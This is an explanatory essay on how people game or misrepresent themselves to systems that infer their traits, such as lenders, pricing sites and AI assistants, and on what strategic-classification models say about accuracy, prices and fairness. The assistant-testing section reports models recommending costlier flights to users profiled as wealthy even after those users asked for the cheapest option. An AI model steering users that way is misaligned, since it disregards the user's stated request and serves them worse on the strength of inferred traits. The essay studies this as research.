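# How people misrepresent themselves to systems that infer their traits, and what it does to fairness

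## How systems infer traits and how people can mislead them

Many companies treat people differently based on traits they cannot observe. A lender does not know whether an applicant will repay, a shop does not know how much a customer is willing to pay, and the maker of an AI assistant does not know how much schooling a user has had. Their systems guess these traits from the behaviour and data available, such as a spelling mistake or a phone model. The guess is an *inferred trait*, and each piece of behaviour or data used to make it is a *cue*. Many of these traits are part of a person's *socioeconomic status*, their social position based on income, education and occupation.

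People who know or suspect this sometimes change what they say or do to get a more favourable guess. This is very common. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) gives the examples of teenagers who take crash courses for college admission tests and would-be home buyers who use credit cards and pay them off because lenders look for that history. *Gaming* is any change in behaviour meant to influence a system's decision, whether or not it misleads the system. *Misrepresentation* is gaming in which a person makes a false statement or alters a cue so that the system infers a trait the person lacks.

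### A loan app and a travel site

Imagine Marta, who works in an office in Denver. She wants to buy a boiler on credit and a flight to Chicago for a wedding. It is one in the morning, and she is typing in lowercase on an Android phone. Her email is a Yahoo address she has had since school. She inherited some money last year, and her inbox has two emails about the investment account.

A loan app can draw on data from an applicant's phone before she states her income. Alok, Ghosh and Gupta (2019) used the records of a financial technology firm in India and found that cues such as the kinds of apps on an applicant's phone, the number of apps, and the operating system predicted loan approvals and defaults better than a credit score did. Adding call logs further improved the prediction of default.

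A German furniture shop gives a closer view. It ships goods first and sends the bill afterwards, so each sale is a small loan. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 270,000 of its sales and counted a default when a customer ignored three reminders and the shop passed the claim to a debt collector. Among customers with a credit bureau score, 0.94% defaulted. The rate varied a good deal with things nobody would think of as financial information:

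| Cue | Safer value | Default rate | Riskier value | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop | 0.74% | Mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Operating system | iOS | 1.07% | Android | 1.79% |
| Email host | T-Online | 0.51% | Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Name and address | With capitals | 0.84% | In lowercase | 2.14% |
| Time of order | 6 p.m. to midnight | 0.85% | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Email address at first try | Correct | 0.88% | Contains an error | 5.09% |

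Every row but the last counts against Marta. Berg and colleagues treat the device and the email host as stand-ins for income, and the hour of the order as a hint of self-control. Together, ten such cues predicted default slightly better than the bureau score. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, a model using only these cues picked out the defaulter 69.6% of the time, against 68.3% for the score alone and 73.6% for the two combined. The shop let customers pay by invoice only if their predicted chance of default was 10% or less, but it did not change the price. Of the customers who could pay by invoice, 85% completed the purchase, against 45% of those who could not, though the two groups differed in other ways too.

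These are averages over groups, and weak ones. About 98 of every 100 people who typed in lowercase paid their bill.

The travel site's treatment of Marta is harder to document because sellers seldom publish their pricing rules. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission released initial findings from the documents of six firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey. They found that retailers can use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts to tailor prices or choose which products appear first. To protect confidentiality, they gave only hypothetical examples, such as a site that shows more expensive baby thermometers to someone it has profiled as a new parent. A travel site with the same tools could infer from Marta's repeated searches for one weekend that she will fly at any price. It could then quote her a higher fare. This would be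 *personalised pricing*, which means charging different prices for the same thing according to what the seller knows or infers about the buyer. Alternatively, the site could leave every fare unchanged and list the expensive ones first.

### What an assistant learns about its user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts well across an enormous collection of writing, and then train it further to give useful answers. The model usually does not change when Marta talks to it, so any information it uses about her has to arrive with her question.

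*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, describes how systems get information about their users. In the simplest case, Marta mentions her job or fills in a settings page, and the software attaches this information to her later messages. The software also sends earlier turns of the conversation back to the model. With saved memory, the company stores old chats, or details extracted from them such as a name, a city or a family member, and supplies them in later conversations when they seem relevant. An assistant may also look things up in her documents, purchases or email. Some products also use other models to compress a user's behaviour into a string of numbers, which makes it hard for anyone to say which traits the numbers capture.

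The remaining route is inference from wording, which requires no disclosure. The writing that developers train on comes from people of every class and trade, and a model learns which spellings, idioms and worries tend to go with which writers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that medical, legal and salary answers shifted with the identity that wording alone suggested. Marta may be able to open and edit the part of an assistant's *user model* that is stored in a file, but she cannot delete the part that forms anew each time the program processes her sentences.

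Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested how assistants use what they know about a user. They invented 32 users who differed in wealth, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood, and sent 13 language models the same requests from each. A user might mention a meeting in Chicago, for example. The models chose from a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver, priced from $91 to $883. When given a user's profile, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average for wealthy users than for users in financial trouble. For GPT-5.5 the gap was $92. The gap disappeared when the models had no profile and could see only the subject lines of emails. When Opus could open two emails, Opus's gap was $248.

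So Marta's two messages about the investment account may be enough for the assistant to treat her as rich, on the same night that the loan app treats her as a risk.

### Four responses

Suppose she finds out. She could *state something false*, such as by entering a higher salary on the loan form or telling the assistant that she is a student. Bambauer and Zarsky class this as altered input, along with reporting false income on a tax return. She can do this wherever a system relies on what people report about themselves.

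She can also *alter a cue*. She waits until the afternoon, borrows a laptop, and types her name with capitals. Everything she enters is true, but these cues no longer reflect her habits.

Or she can *withhold information*, by blocking trackers or disconnecting her inbox. The results are uneven. In the German shop, 14% of customers blocked tracking, and their default rate hardly differed from everyone else's, so the refusal revealed little. In the tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, blocking a user's financial details removed most of the gap between rich and poor. But blocking employment details widened GPT-5.5's gap in recommended health insurance from $122 to $171 a month, probably because the model then relied more on the financial details it still had. Withholding works if the person knows which cue matters. People can also withhold information collectively through obfuscation, which hides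 true information among false. When police were rumoured to be using Facebook to identify protesters at Standing Rock, more than a million users checked in there.

Finally, Marta can *really change*. A driver whose insurer monitors braking may start to drive more carefully, and then the lower premium reflects a lower risk. Bambauer and Zarsky do not count this as gaming. They use the word only for changes that alter the estimate but not the trait, such as buying carrots without eating them or strapping a fitness tracker to a dog. They still find the border blurry. The tracker data could be a false report of who took the steps, or a true report that the steps were taken. Similarly, a home buyer who pays off a card each month only to impress a lender has still paid bills on time for a year.

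### Why a system often cannot tell them apart

The furniture shop's software receives a name with capital letters but no information about why the customer typed it that way. One customer has always typed that way, another read about the trick online, and a third has recently become more careful in general. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, point out that an unmodified algorithm must return the same result whenever it gets the same input. A human interviewer, by contrast, might notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit and give the suits less weight.

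A lender can ask for a payslip, which exposes a false salary but not a faked use of capital letters. It can also wait to see who repays, but in the German shop a bad debt took about three and a half months to reach the collector, and a default does not show whether the customer had misrepresented themselves.

Cofone and Strandburg borrow a distinction from signalling theory, the branch of game theory that studies how people convey information about themselves. *Indices* are features a person cannot change, such as height. *Signals* are features a person can influence, and a signal is informative when it is easy to send for people who have the trait and hard for people who lack it. An employee who promises to work hard if promoted is offering what economists call cheap talk. Working hard for several weeks beforehand is better evidence, though the employee may slack off later. By this standard,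 capital letters are a poor signal because anyone can easily type them, while a T-Online address is a better one because customers got it only by buying a package from that internet provider. Economic models of gaming are based on a cue's *manipulation cost*, which is the effort, money, knowledge or risk it takes to change the cue.

Cofone and Strandburg think that companies exaggerate the danger. They argue that a rule combining many features in complicated ways is hard to understand, and that beating it would take coordinated changes to many of those features. This argument is persuasive for a model with thousands of inputs, but less so for the furniture shop's model, which has ten. Marta could change half of them in a day if somebody gave her the list. Berg and colleagues expect people to adapt once lenders use such cues widely, and compare this to wearing an expensive suit to visit the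 bank, as people once did. They add that managing one's digital traces, unlike wearing a suit, affects all of daily life.

Cofone and Strandburg note that a strategic change can correct a system's error. If Marta is one of the 98 in 100 lowercase typists who would have paid, her new capitals make the shop's prediction more accurate. She has gamed the shop but has not misrepresented herself, because she has the trait it now infers.

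### Looking richer and looking poorer

On the loan app, Marta wants to look richer, or at least more financially stable, than her cues suggest. With an assistant, she may want to look better educated to get a fuller answer. Sampson and Bogen worry that a system that simplifies its explanations for someone with limited English might also recommend them fewer professions, and that it might steer students from poor neighbourhoods towards subjects with worse prospects.

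People benefit from looking poorer on the travel site or in an application for financial aid. Bambauer and Zarsky leave willingness to pay out of their analysis because they consider it hard to game, since economists have designed auctions and similar procedures that push bidders to reveal how much they value an item. But a website that guesses willingness to pay from mouse movements and past searches is not running such an auction, and people can mislead it with the same tricks that work on a lender.

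People may want to look rich for one decision and poor for another, and these aims conflict when the same cue affects both. An iPhone, for example, helps with credit but may lead to higher fares. An assistant that uses one user model for everything makes the conflict worse, and it is not always obvious whether a person is better off looking rich or poor. In tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, users who looked poor got cheaper flights but weaker insurance, while users who looked rich got insurance plans with lower deductibles and broader cover.

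The same tests suggest that a rich user has little need to pretend to be poor. Compared with recommendations made without any information about the user, those based on personal data were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 less expensive for poor users when the product was a flight. For insurance, they were $172 a month more expensive for wealthy users and $14 a month less expensive for poor users, though the $14 difference could be chance. A wealthy person could therefore avoid most of the price gap by withholding personal information. Posing as poor would save a little more on flights and almost nothing more on insurance.

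### Systems that sort and systems that serve

The loan app and the travel site exist to sort people, and their owners gain when they sort accurately. Berg and colleagues estimate that the new cues cut the furniture shop's defaults by about a third and saved it about €35,000 a month. Some customers gained too, because people with low credit bureau scores but good digital cues could now buy on credit. But the shop loses money when a customer who will not pay passes for one who will.

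An assistant is supposed to work for its user, so lying to it can hurt the person who lies. If Marta claims to be a nurse to get a franker medical answer, the answer may skip an explanation she needs. Users are usually better off being candid with a system that really serves them.

Serving and sorting can occur in the same product, even when nobody intends it. When the invented users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended fares averaging $336 to the wealthy and $128 to the poor. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed gaps of about $20. No one had instructed the models to take wealth into account. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that a rich traveller who expresses no preference may want the more expensive flight, but that doesn't justify recommending it to someone who asked for the cheapest. An explicit price limit brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable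 models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. With most assistants, then, Marta would do better to name a maximum price than to pretend to be poor.

Advertising adds a commercial reason to sort users. By October 2026, about eight months after ads first appeared in ChatGPT, they were running in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and an auction picks the ad. Ads on the Free and Go plans draw on the topic of the current conversation and not on past chats or memories, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI also says that it labels ads clearly and that they do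 not influence the assistant's answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

If those rules hold, the answer helps the user while the advertising space beside it sorts users, and both rely on the same words. In September 2026 the company also began to test Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced these agents, which businesses sponsor and users can talk to after clicking on an ad. Marta might tell the assistant exactly how much she can spend on a boiler to get better advice, then click on an ad and start talking to a seller's agent, to which she would rather have given a lower figure.

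## What economic models say gaming does to predictions and prices

Once a company knows that people like Marta change their cues, it can change how it interprets those cues, and people can respond again. Economists and computer scientists study this interaction as a game. Their models help explain when gaming makes a system's predictions unreliable, when it only wastes people's effort, and who pays more because of it.

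### The basic game

The company moves first by committing to a rule that turns cues into decisions. People see the rule and decide whether to change their cues, and the company then applies the rule to whatever they submit. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the version that later work builds on. In it, the company is called Jury and the applicant Contestant. Jury wants to classify people correctly by the cues they had before any gaming. Contestant wants to be accepted while keeping the cost of changing those cues low. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by getting in, and will game the rule only if changing the cues costs less than 2.

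Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy books they won't read. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and parents will spend up to the price of 50 books to get a place. If the school requires 100 books, any family with more than 50 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 150, a family with 120 books will buy 30 more, but a family with 90 would need 60, so it won't try. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but some families have to buy books they won't read.

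Hardt and colleagues' main result is that this kind of correction applies far beyond school admissions. It holds when manipulation costs are *separable*, meaning that the cost of moving from one set of cues to another is a number that depends only on the new set minus a number that depends only on the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. For such costs, they give an efficient algorithm that learns a *strategy-robust rule*, which is trained to allow for the gaming it will cause. The company can bring the rule's accuracy as close as it likes to the best that any rule could achieve against people who game it.

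Hardt and colleagues prove that when gaming costs can take any form, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve. These results concern the worst case, and a company can still do well in practice. When Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was off.

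### If everyone can game equally well

Many scores fall on a scale rather than being a yes or no. The simplest is a straight line, α + βx, where x is the person's cue, β is the weight the company gives it, and α is a constant. Someone whose natural cue is x can show x′ instead, at a cost of ½c(x′ − x)². Doubling the change therefore quadruples the cost. A higher c makes the cue harder to fake.

The person picks x′ to make α + βx′ − ½c(x′ − x)² as large as possible. Each extra unit of x′ adds β to the score and costs c(x′ − x) in effort. It pays to continue until the two are equal, which gives

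- a shift in the cue of β/c,
- a gain in score of β × β/c = β²/c,
- an effort cost of ½c(β/c)² = β²/(2c), which is half the gain.

Suppose a loan app cuts its fee by $4 for each phone call an applicant makes in a week, because people who make many calls tend to repay. If c is 2, each applicant makes two extra calls, which take $4 worth of effort and lower the fee by another $8.

If c is the same for everyone, every discount rises by $8, and the app can lower α by $8 to restore the original discounts. The ranking of applicants doesn't change, so the app predicts repayment as well as before. The only loss is the applicants' effort, and no applicant would gain by stopping alone, because giving up the extra calls would save $4 of effort but lose $8 of discount. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, note that a firm may be content with this outcome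 even though a planner who cared about the applicants would not be.

### Why unequal costs do the damage

If half the applicants find it easier to make calls, with a c of 0.5, they make eight extra calls and gain $32, while the others still make two and gain $8. The average gain is $20. If the app lowers α by $20, the applicants who find calls easier end up $12 above where they should be and the others $12 below. Changing α moves everyone by the same amount, so it can't fix both errors.

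Gaming also makes the ranking less accurate. Someone who naturally makes 10 calls a week and games easily now makes 18, and so does someone who naturally makes 16 and finds gaming harder, so the app records the same number for both. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe people by their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can do more. When the reward for a high action increases, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

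They also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to existing observers. If landlords and insurers started checking the same call records as the loan app, applicants would have more reason to inflate them, and the app's predictions would get worse even though the app itself hadn't changed.

A company can limit the damage by relying less on the cue. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out by how much. In their simplest example, natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and the units are such that a person's cue is the natural action plus β times gaming ability. Once the company has set the best constant, its average squared error is

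(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first part is the error from giving the cue too little weight, and the second is the noise from gaming. A naive company that trains on ungamed data picks a weight of 1 and has an error of 1. It would have the same error with a weight of 0, so using the cue this way is no better than ignoring it.

If the company keeps retraining on gamed data, it may settle at a weight of about 0.68, where the rule best fits the behaviour it produces. The error there is about 0.32. The error is lowest, at about 0.29, when the weight is lower still, at about 0.59. Cutting the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit to that behaviour, because the fit is at its best there, but it also reduces gaming, which lowers the error straight away.

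The last step is a small improvement in this example, though Frankel and Kartik show that it can be very large when people with low natural actions are the best at gaming. A weight of 0.59 is also hard to maintain. People game less at that weight, so the data become more reliable, and an analyst would recommend raising it to 0.74. A dominant search engine could ignore that advice. A bank with many competitors probably couldn't, because it would lose business to banks that used the data fully, so Frankel and Kartik treat 0.68 as their prediction for a competitive market.

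Gaming can make predictions more accurate when the people with the desired trait are also the ones who can change the cue most easily, because the cue is then an informative signal. Björkegren and colleagues give simulated examples of this. Accuracy suffers when people's ability to game the system depends on things that have little to do with what the company wants to know, such as free time or a friend who knows how the app works.

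### A simulation of retraining

In the later version of their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren and colleagues simulated 10,000 people whose correct score depended mostly on one of three cues, which was also the easiest to change. A random half of the people could change any cue ten times as easily as the rest. They compared a strategy-robust rule with an ordinary regression, which finds the weights that best fit past data, and with the same regression retrained after each round of gaming.

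| Rule | Weights on the three cues | Squared error in training | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The linear formula accounts for nearly all of the jump in squared error from 0.25 to 4,198. With a weight of about 3, a poor gamer (c = 1) gains about 9 points and a good gamer (c = 0.1) gains about 90. The average of 9² and 90² is roughly 4,090. Lowering the constant by the average gain would still leave a squared error of about 1,640, all of it due to the difference between good and poor gamers' gains.

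Retraining fails because each new rule is fitted to how people behaved under the previous one, and they change their behavior again once it is in use. After the first round, people have gamed the first cue so much that the regression drops it and relies on the other two. People then change those and leave the first alone, so it looks reliable again and the next regression goes back to it. After 1,000 rounds, the weight on the first cue was still alternating between high and low, and the rule predicted badly either way, with a squared error in use of 8,401 in one round and 1,101 in the next. The error on the training data looked small in every round, so a company that checked only that figure would have thought its system was working.

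Björkegren and colleagues report in a 2026 appendix that training on all past rounds together reduces the swings, but that this approach takes several rounds to settle and still does worse than the strategy-robust rule. LASSO, a common method that shrinks weights and drops weak cues, does not help either. In another of their simulations, it first dropped the cue that was harder to fake, because that cue was slightly less predictive in the ungamed data.

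The strategy-robust rule cuts the weight on the easy cue by about nine-tenths and lowers the constant from 0.20 to −0.94, which almost exactly matches the average gain from the remaining gaming. Its error is higher in training than in use because it subtracts points for gaming that the people in the training data have not done.

An error of 6.86 is far lower than 4,198, but it is still large. The simulation's settings imply that giving everyone the same score would produce an error of about 10, so the strategy-robust rule recovers less than a third of the information the cues could have given the company without gaming. Björkegren and colleagues chose these settings to illustrate a case where gaming matters a great deal, and the rule also had the advantage of being built with the correct distribution of gaming costs. In the 2018 version, a similar rule that overestimated these costs twofold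 still predicted much better than ordinary regression.

### Prices when buyers can hide what they would pay

A reliable borrower and a lender both benefit when the lender accurately predicts that the borrower will repay. But buyers and sellers are in direct conflict over prices, because a buyer who would pay a lot gains when the seller believes they would pay less.

Suppose a seller has 100 potential buyers and a product that costs nothing to make. Some buyers value it at $10 and the rest at $6. If the seller cannot tell them apart, it can charge $6 and earn $600, or charge $10 and sell only to the high-value buyers. The higher price earns more if more than 60 buyers value the product at $10. If 70 do, the seller earns $700, and the other 30 go without a product they would have bought for $6.

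Now give the seller a cue, such as phone model, that separates the two groups. It can charge $10 and $6, sell to everyone, and earn $880. The 30 low-value buyers at least get the product. But the high-value buyers can save $4 by altering the cue, so the prices the seller can sustain depend on what a disguise costs them:

| Cost of disguise | Price for high-value cue | Price for low-value cue | Revenue | Who buys |
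|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 or more | $10 | $6 | $880 | Everyone |
| $2 | $8 | $6 | $740 | Everyone |
| $1 | $10 | $10 | $700 | High-value buyers only |

When a disguise costs $2, the seller can charge the two groups different prices only if the gap is at most $2. High-value buyers pay $8 without disguising themselves, because the seller has kept the gap too small for a disguise to save them money. When a disguise costs $1, the seller could earn at most $670 from two prices, so it charges everyone $10 instead. Low-value buyers lose their discount because high-value buyers could have faked the cue that qualified them for it.

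With 50 high-value buyers, the effect reverses. A seller without a cue would charge $6, so the cue's only effect is to raise the price for half the buyers, and easy disguises bring that price back down. Whether gaming helps or harms buyers therefore depends on what the seller would charge without the cue.

The $8 price also requires the seller to keep its word. Once only high-value buyers show the high-value cue, the seller would like to charge them $10, just as Frankel and Kartik's company would like to raise its weight to 0.74. Tan, in *Price Discrimination With Manipulable Observables*, finds that if a seller sets its prices covertly, gaming lets it divide buyers only coarsely, which limits price discrimination. If it has to post its prices, and so commit to them, every buyer ends up paying a personalised price, though buyers are not always worse off. A law that forced sellers to publish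 their pricing rules could therefore make personalised pricing more precise.

### Prices based on past purchases

Sellers can also use an earlier purchase as a cue, which buyers can change by not buying. Most theory about such pricing assumes that buyers don't think ahead. *Strategic responses to personalized pricing and demand for privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2024) lists a few exceptions, including models by Taylor (2004) and by Acquisti and Varian, in which buyers use their purchases to influence later prices.

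*Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) studies a monopolist that can commit to its prices and sells to rational buyers whose valuations stay the same. It finds that the seller could set prices that separate high-value from low-value buyers, but would never profit from doing so. The example above shows why. Suppose the same 100 buyers, 70 of them high-value, visit twice and want the product each time. Charging $10 on both visits earns $1,400, and charging $6 earns $1,200.

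To use purchase history, the seller has to offer $6 on the second visit to people who did not buy on the first. A high-value buyer can then skip the first purchase, pay $6 on the second visit and gain $4. To prevent that, the seller must let high-value buyers gain at least $4 if they buy twice, so it can charge them at most $16 in total, for example $8 each time. It earns $1,120 from them and $180 from the low-value buyers, or $1,300 in total. For this or any other mix of buyers, the total is halfway between the revenues from the two single prices, so one of the single prices always earns at least as much.

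The result depends on buyers thinking ahead and the seller selling the same thing each time. Acquisti and Varian then relax the second condition, for instance by letting the seller offer returning customers better service, which would give buyers a reason to let the seller recognise them.

Bonatti and Cisternas (2019), in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, model a market closer to modern data broking. A buyer deals with a series of firms, and each sets its price using a score built from imperfect records of the buyer's past purchases. Naive buyers, who do not realise that today's purchase affects tomorrow's price, always lose. Strategic buyers purchase less to keep their score down, which is itself a loss to them but also forces the current firm to lower its price. Buyers with a high willingness to pay get that discount on many units, and some gain enough to be better off being tracked.

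The firms' best defence is to use scores that give too much importance to old purchases. Such a score is a worse guide to what the buyer wants now, so prices react to it less at first, and buyers have less reason to hold back on purchases. This defence resembles the lower weight in Frankel and Kartik's model.

All this changes if buyers cannot see their scores. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Liberty Street Economics, 2022) explains why. A buyer who can see her score knows what price it should lead to, so she can recognise an unusually high price and refuse it. If the score is hidden, she takes a high price as a sign that firms think she will pay a lot and that prices will stay high. She then expects to buy little in future and has less to gain from a lower score, so she cuts back less when the price rises. Firms take advantage of this by making their prices more sensitive to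 the score. Average prices go up, and a strategic buyer can end up worse off than a naive one.

This seems to contradict Tan's finding about transparency because the two models make different information visible. Tan's seller publishes its prices, which helps it keep promises about them. The firms in Bonatti and Cisternas's model let a buyer see her own score, which helps her judge an offer. Showing buyers their scores is more likely to help them than publishing prices, though the evidence for both is theoretical, and Bonatti and Cisternas deliberately left out any benefits of data beyond its effect on prices.

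### The least realistic assumptions

Most of these models assume that people know the rule, respond to it rationally and face a single decision. The first assumption is the least realistic. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that companies may hide their rules to prevent gaming, and that people will still try to game them. Hardt and colleagues defend the assumption as prudent, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. That is reasonable advice for a lender, but the assumption does not describe Marta, who has no list of the cues that count against her. It fits an assistant even less, because the developers never wrote down a rule about users' social class.

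The assumption that people respond rationally is also wrong, but perhaps less badly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to replace the perfectly rational applicant with a more realistic one. But when Björkegren and colleagues paid people in Kenya to change how they used their phones, the changes were roughly proportional to the reward, as the linear model predicts. Bó and colleagues, who studied prices based on film ratings, found that people do much worse when they have to guess the rule. Many responses that look irrational may therefore come from not knowing the rule.

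Models that assume a single decision describe a loan application reasonably well, but they poorly describe an assistant that someone uses every day. A person who wants to appear better educated to an assistant has to do so in every message, which takes more effort than typing one name with capitals. The pricing models with repeat purchases show that long relationships also change how much people gain by misrepresenting themselves.

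The linear model also applies when a company keeps its rule secret. Someone who doesn't know which cue matters effectively has a very high c, while someone with a friend at the company has a low one. Secrecy may reduce total gaming, but it can also widen the gap between those who can game and those who can't, and that gap is what makes the predictions wrong.

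## What models say about fairness when some people can adapt more easily

Unequal gaming causes errors that tend to favour the same people each time, because gaming takes money, free time and knowledge of how the system works. Several models show who gains and who loses.

### Two borrowers and one fee

Suppose a loan app cuts its fee by $2 for each phone call a customer makes in a week, so β is 2 in the linear model. Marta has free evenings and a friend who knows how the app works, so her c is 1. Daniel has two jobs and no such friend, and his c is 4. Marta makes two extra calls a week, while Daniel makes one extra call every two weeks. Their fees fall by $2.50 on average. To restore its income, the app lowers α by 2.5, which raises everyone's fee by $2.50.

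| | Marta (c = 1) | Daniel (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from extra calls | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost of the effort | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| General fee rise | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Net result | −$0.50 | −$2.00 |

Marta and Daniel are both worse off than if nobody could game the app, but neither would gain by stopping alone. Daniel loses four times as much as Marta, even though he games it less.

Marta comes out ahead if fewer than a third of customers can game as easily as she does. If only one in ten can, the average gain is $1.30, so the fee rises by that much, leaving Marta $0.70 better off and Daniel $0.80 worse off. People who find a good trick therefore have a reason to keep it to themselves. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

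### One cut-off for two groups

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a decision-maker who publishes one rule for making yes-or-no decisions about two groups, one of which finds manipulation harder. Their main example is US college admissions, where access to test preparation tends to vary with income and race.

Suppose a college wants to admit every applicant who would score at least 50 on a test without coaching. A place is worth $100 to each applicant. Coaching costs well-off applicants $5 for each extra point and poor applicants $10, because poor applicants have to give up paid work to attend. Well-off applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 20 points to get in, and poor applicants by up to 10.

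If all the applicants were well-off, the college could set its cut-off at 70. Someone with a natural score of 50 could just reach it, and someone with 49 would not find it worthwhile. If they were all poor, the right cut-off would be 60. The college has both groups and can't treat them differently, so it has to make errors somewhere:

| Cut-off | Well-off applicants it wrongly admits | Poor applicants it wrongly rejects |
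|---|---|---|
| 60 | Natural scores from 40 to 50 | None |
| 65 | Natural scores from 45 to 50 | Natural scores from 50 to 55 |
| 70 | None | Natural scores from 50 to 60 |

A cut-off below 60 would only let in more unqualified people, and one above 70 would only shut out more qualified people. With any cut-off from 60 to 70, the college never wrongly rejects a well-off applicant or wrongly admits a poor one. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds however the college weighs the two kinds of error, and that it also holds with several cues if costs are linear. The school in Hardt and colleagues' example could admit exactly the children it wanted because every family was willing to buy the same number of books. The college cannot do the same, because it applies one rule to two groups and one of them can adapt more easily.

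Which group bears the errors depends on the cut-off. In this example, if the groups are the same size and scores are spread evenly, every cut-off from 60 to 70 produces the same number of errors. But if each extra point takes more money or effort than the last, and one group always needs a fixed multiple of what the other needs, a college that minds both kinds of error equally will choose the strictest cut-off, and all the errors will fall on qualified poor applicants. The first condition is plausible for test scores, which are harder to raise near the top. A lender that loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer would also favour a strict cut-off.

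Even within a group, a cut-off can give different outcomes to people who hardly differ. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed cut-offs inherently violate the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, and notes that gaming increases disparities near the cut-off.

### How a subsidy can leave both groups worse off

An obvious remedy is for the college to help poor applicants pay for coaching. Suppose it has been using a cut-off of 60 and now offers to pay half their costs. Poor applicants can then add 20 points, just like well-off ones, so the college can raise the cut-off to 70 and stop making errors.

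| Applicant | Cut-off 60, no subsidy | Cut-off 70, with subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off, natural score 45 | Pays $75, gets in | Rejected |
| Well-off, natural score 55 | Pays $25, gets in | Pays $75, gets in |
| Poor, natural score 55 | Pays $50, gets in | Pays $75, gets in |
| Poor, natural score 65 | Pays nothing, gets in | Pays $25, gets in |

The subsidy benefits the college but nobody in either group. It halves the price of a point, but poor applicants now need ten more points, and no poor applicant gets in who would have been rejected before.

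In an example from Hu and colleagues, the decision-maker chooses both the cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the subsidy to suit itself. Without a subsidy, it sets the cut-off at 0.398 and classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. When it can offer one, it pays about 44% of that group's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546, which wrongly rejects disadvantaged applicants with natural scores from 0.300 to 0.348. By their cost formula, a disadvantaged applicant with a natural score of 0.35 spends 47% of what acceptance is worth when there is no subsidy, and 99% after the subsidy when there is one.

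Hu and colleagues prove only that such cases exist, and they point out that a conscientious decision-maker can avoid the problem by leaving the cut-off alone. The effect of the subsidy also depends on the original cut-off. If the college had already been using a cut-off of 70, the subsidy would have let in the poor applicants the college was wrongly rejecting and harmed no one else. Hu and colleagues also find cases in which both groups and the decision-maker would prefer that nobody could game the system.

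### Polishing every résumé

A decision-maker can also do the gaming for everyone. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to job applicants who improve their résumés with language models. The researchers took 50 résumés from people in the right occupation and 50 from people in other occupations, had various models rewrite them, and scored all the versions with open-source screening software. For a product manager job, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of the unqualified résumés until they were indistinguishable from those of unaltered qualified ones. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo brought no significant improvement on average. An employer using this software could end up selecting people because they could afford a better model.

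Running the same model on a résumé a second time changed little. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that the employer run every résumé through its own language model and consider the result alongside the original. An applicant who had no help gains a lot from this, while one who had already used a good model gains little. They prove that this narrows the gap between groups and makes hiring more accurate when the employer insists on hiring no unqualified applicants. The gap disappears with enough rewrites of each résumé.

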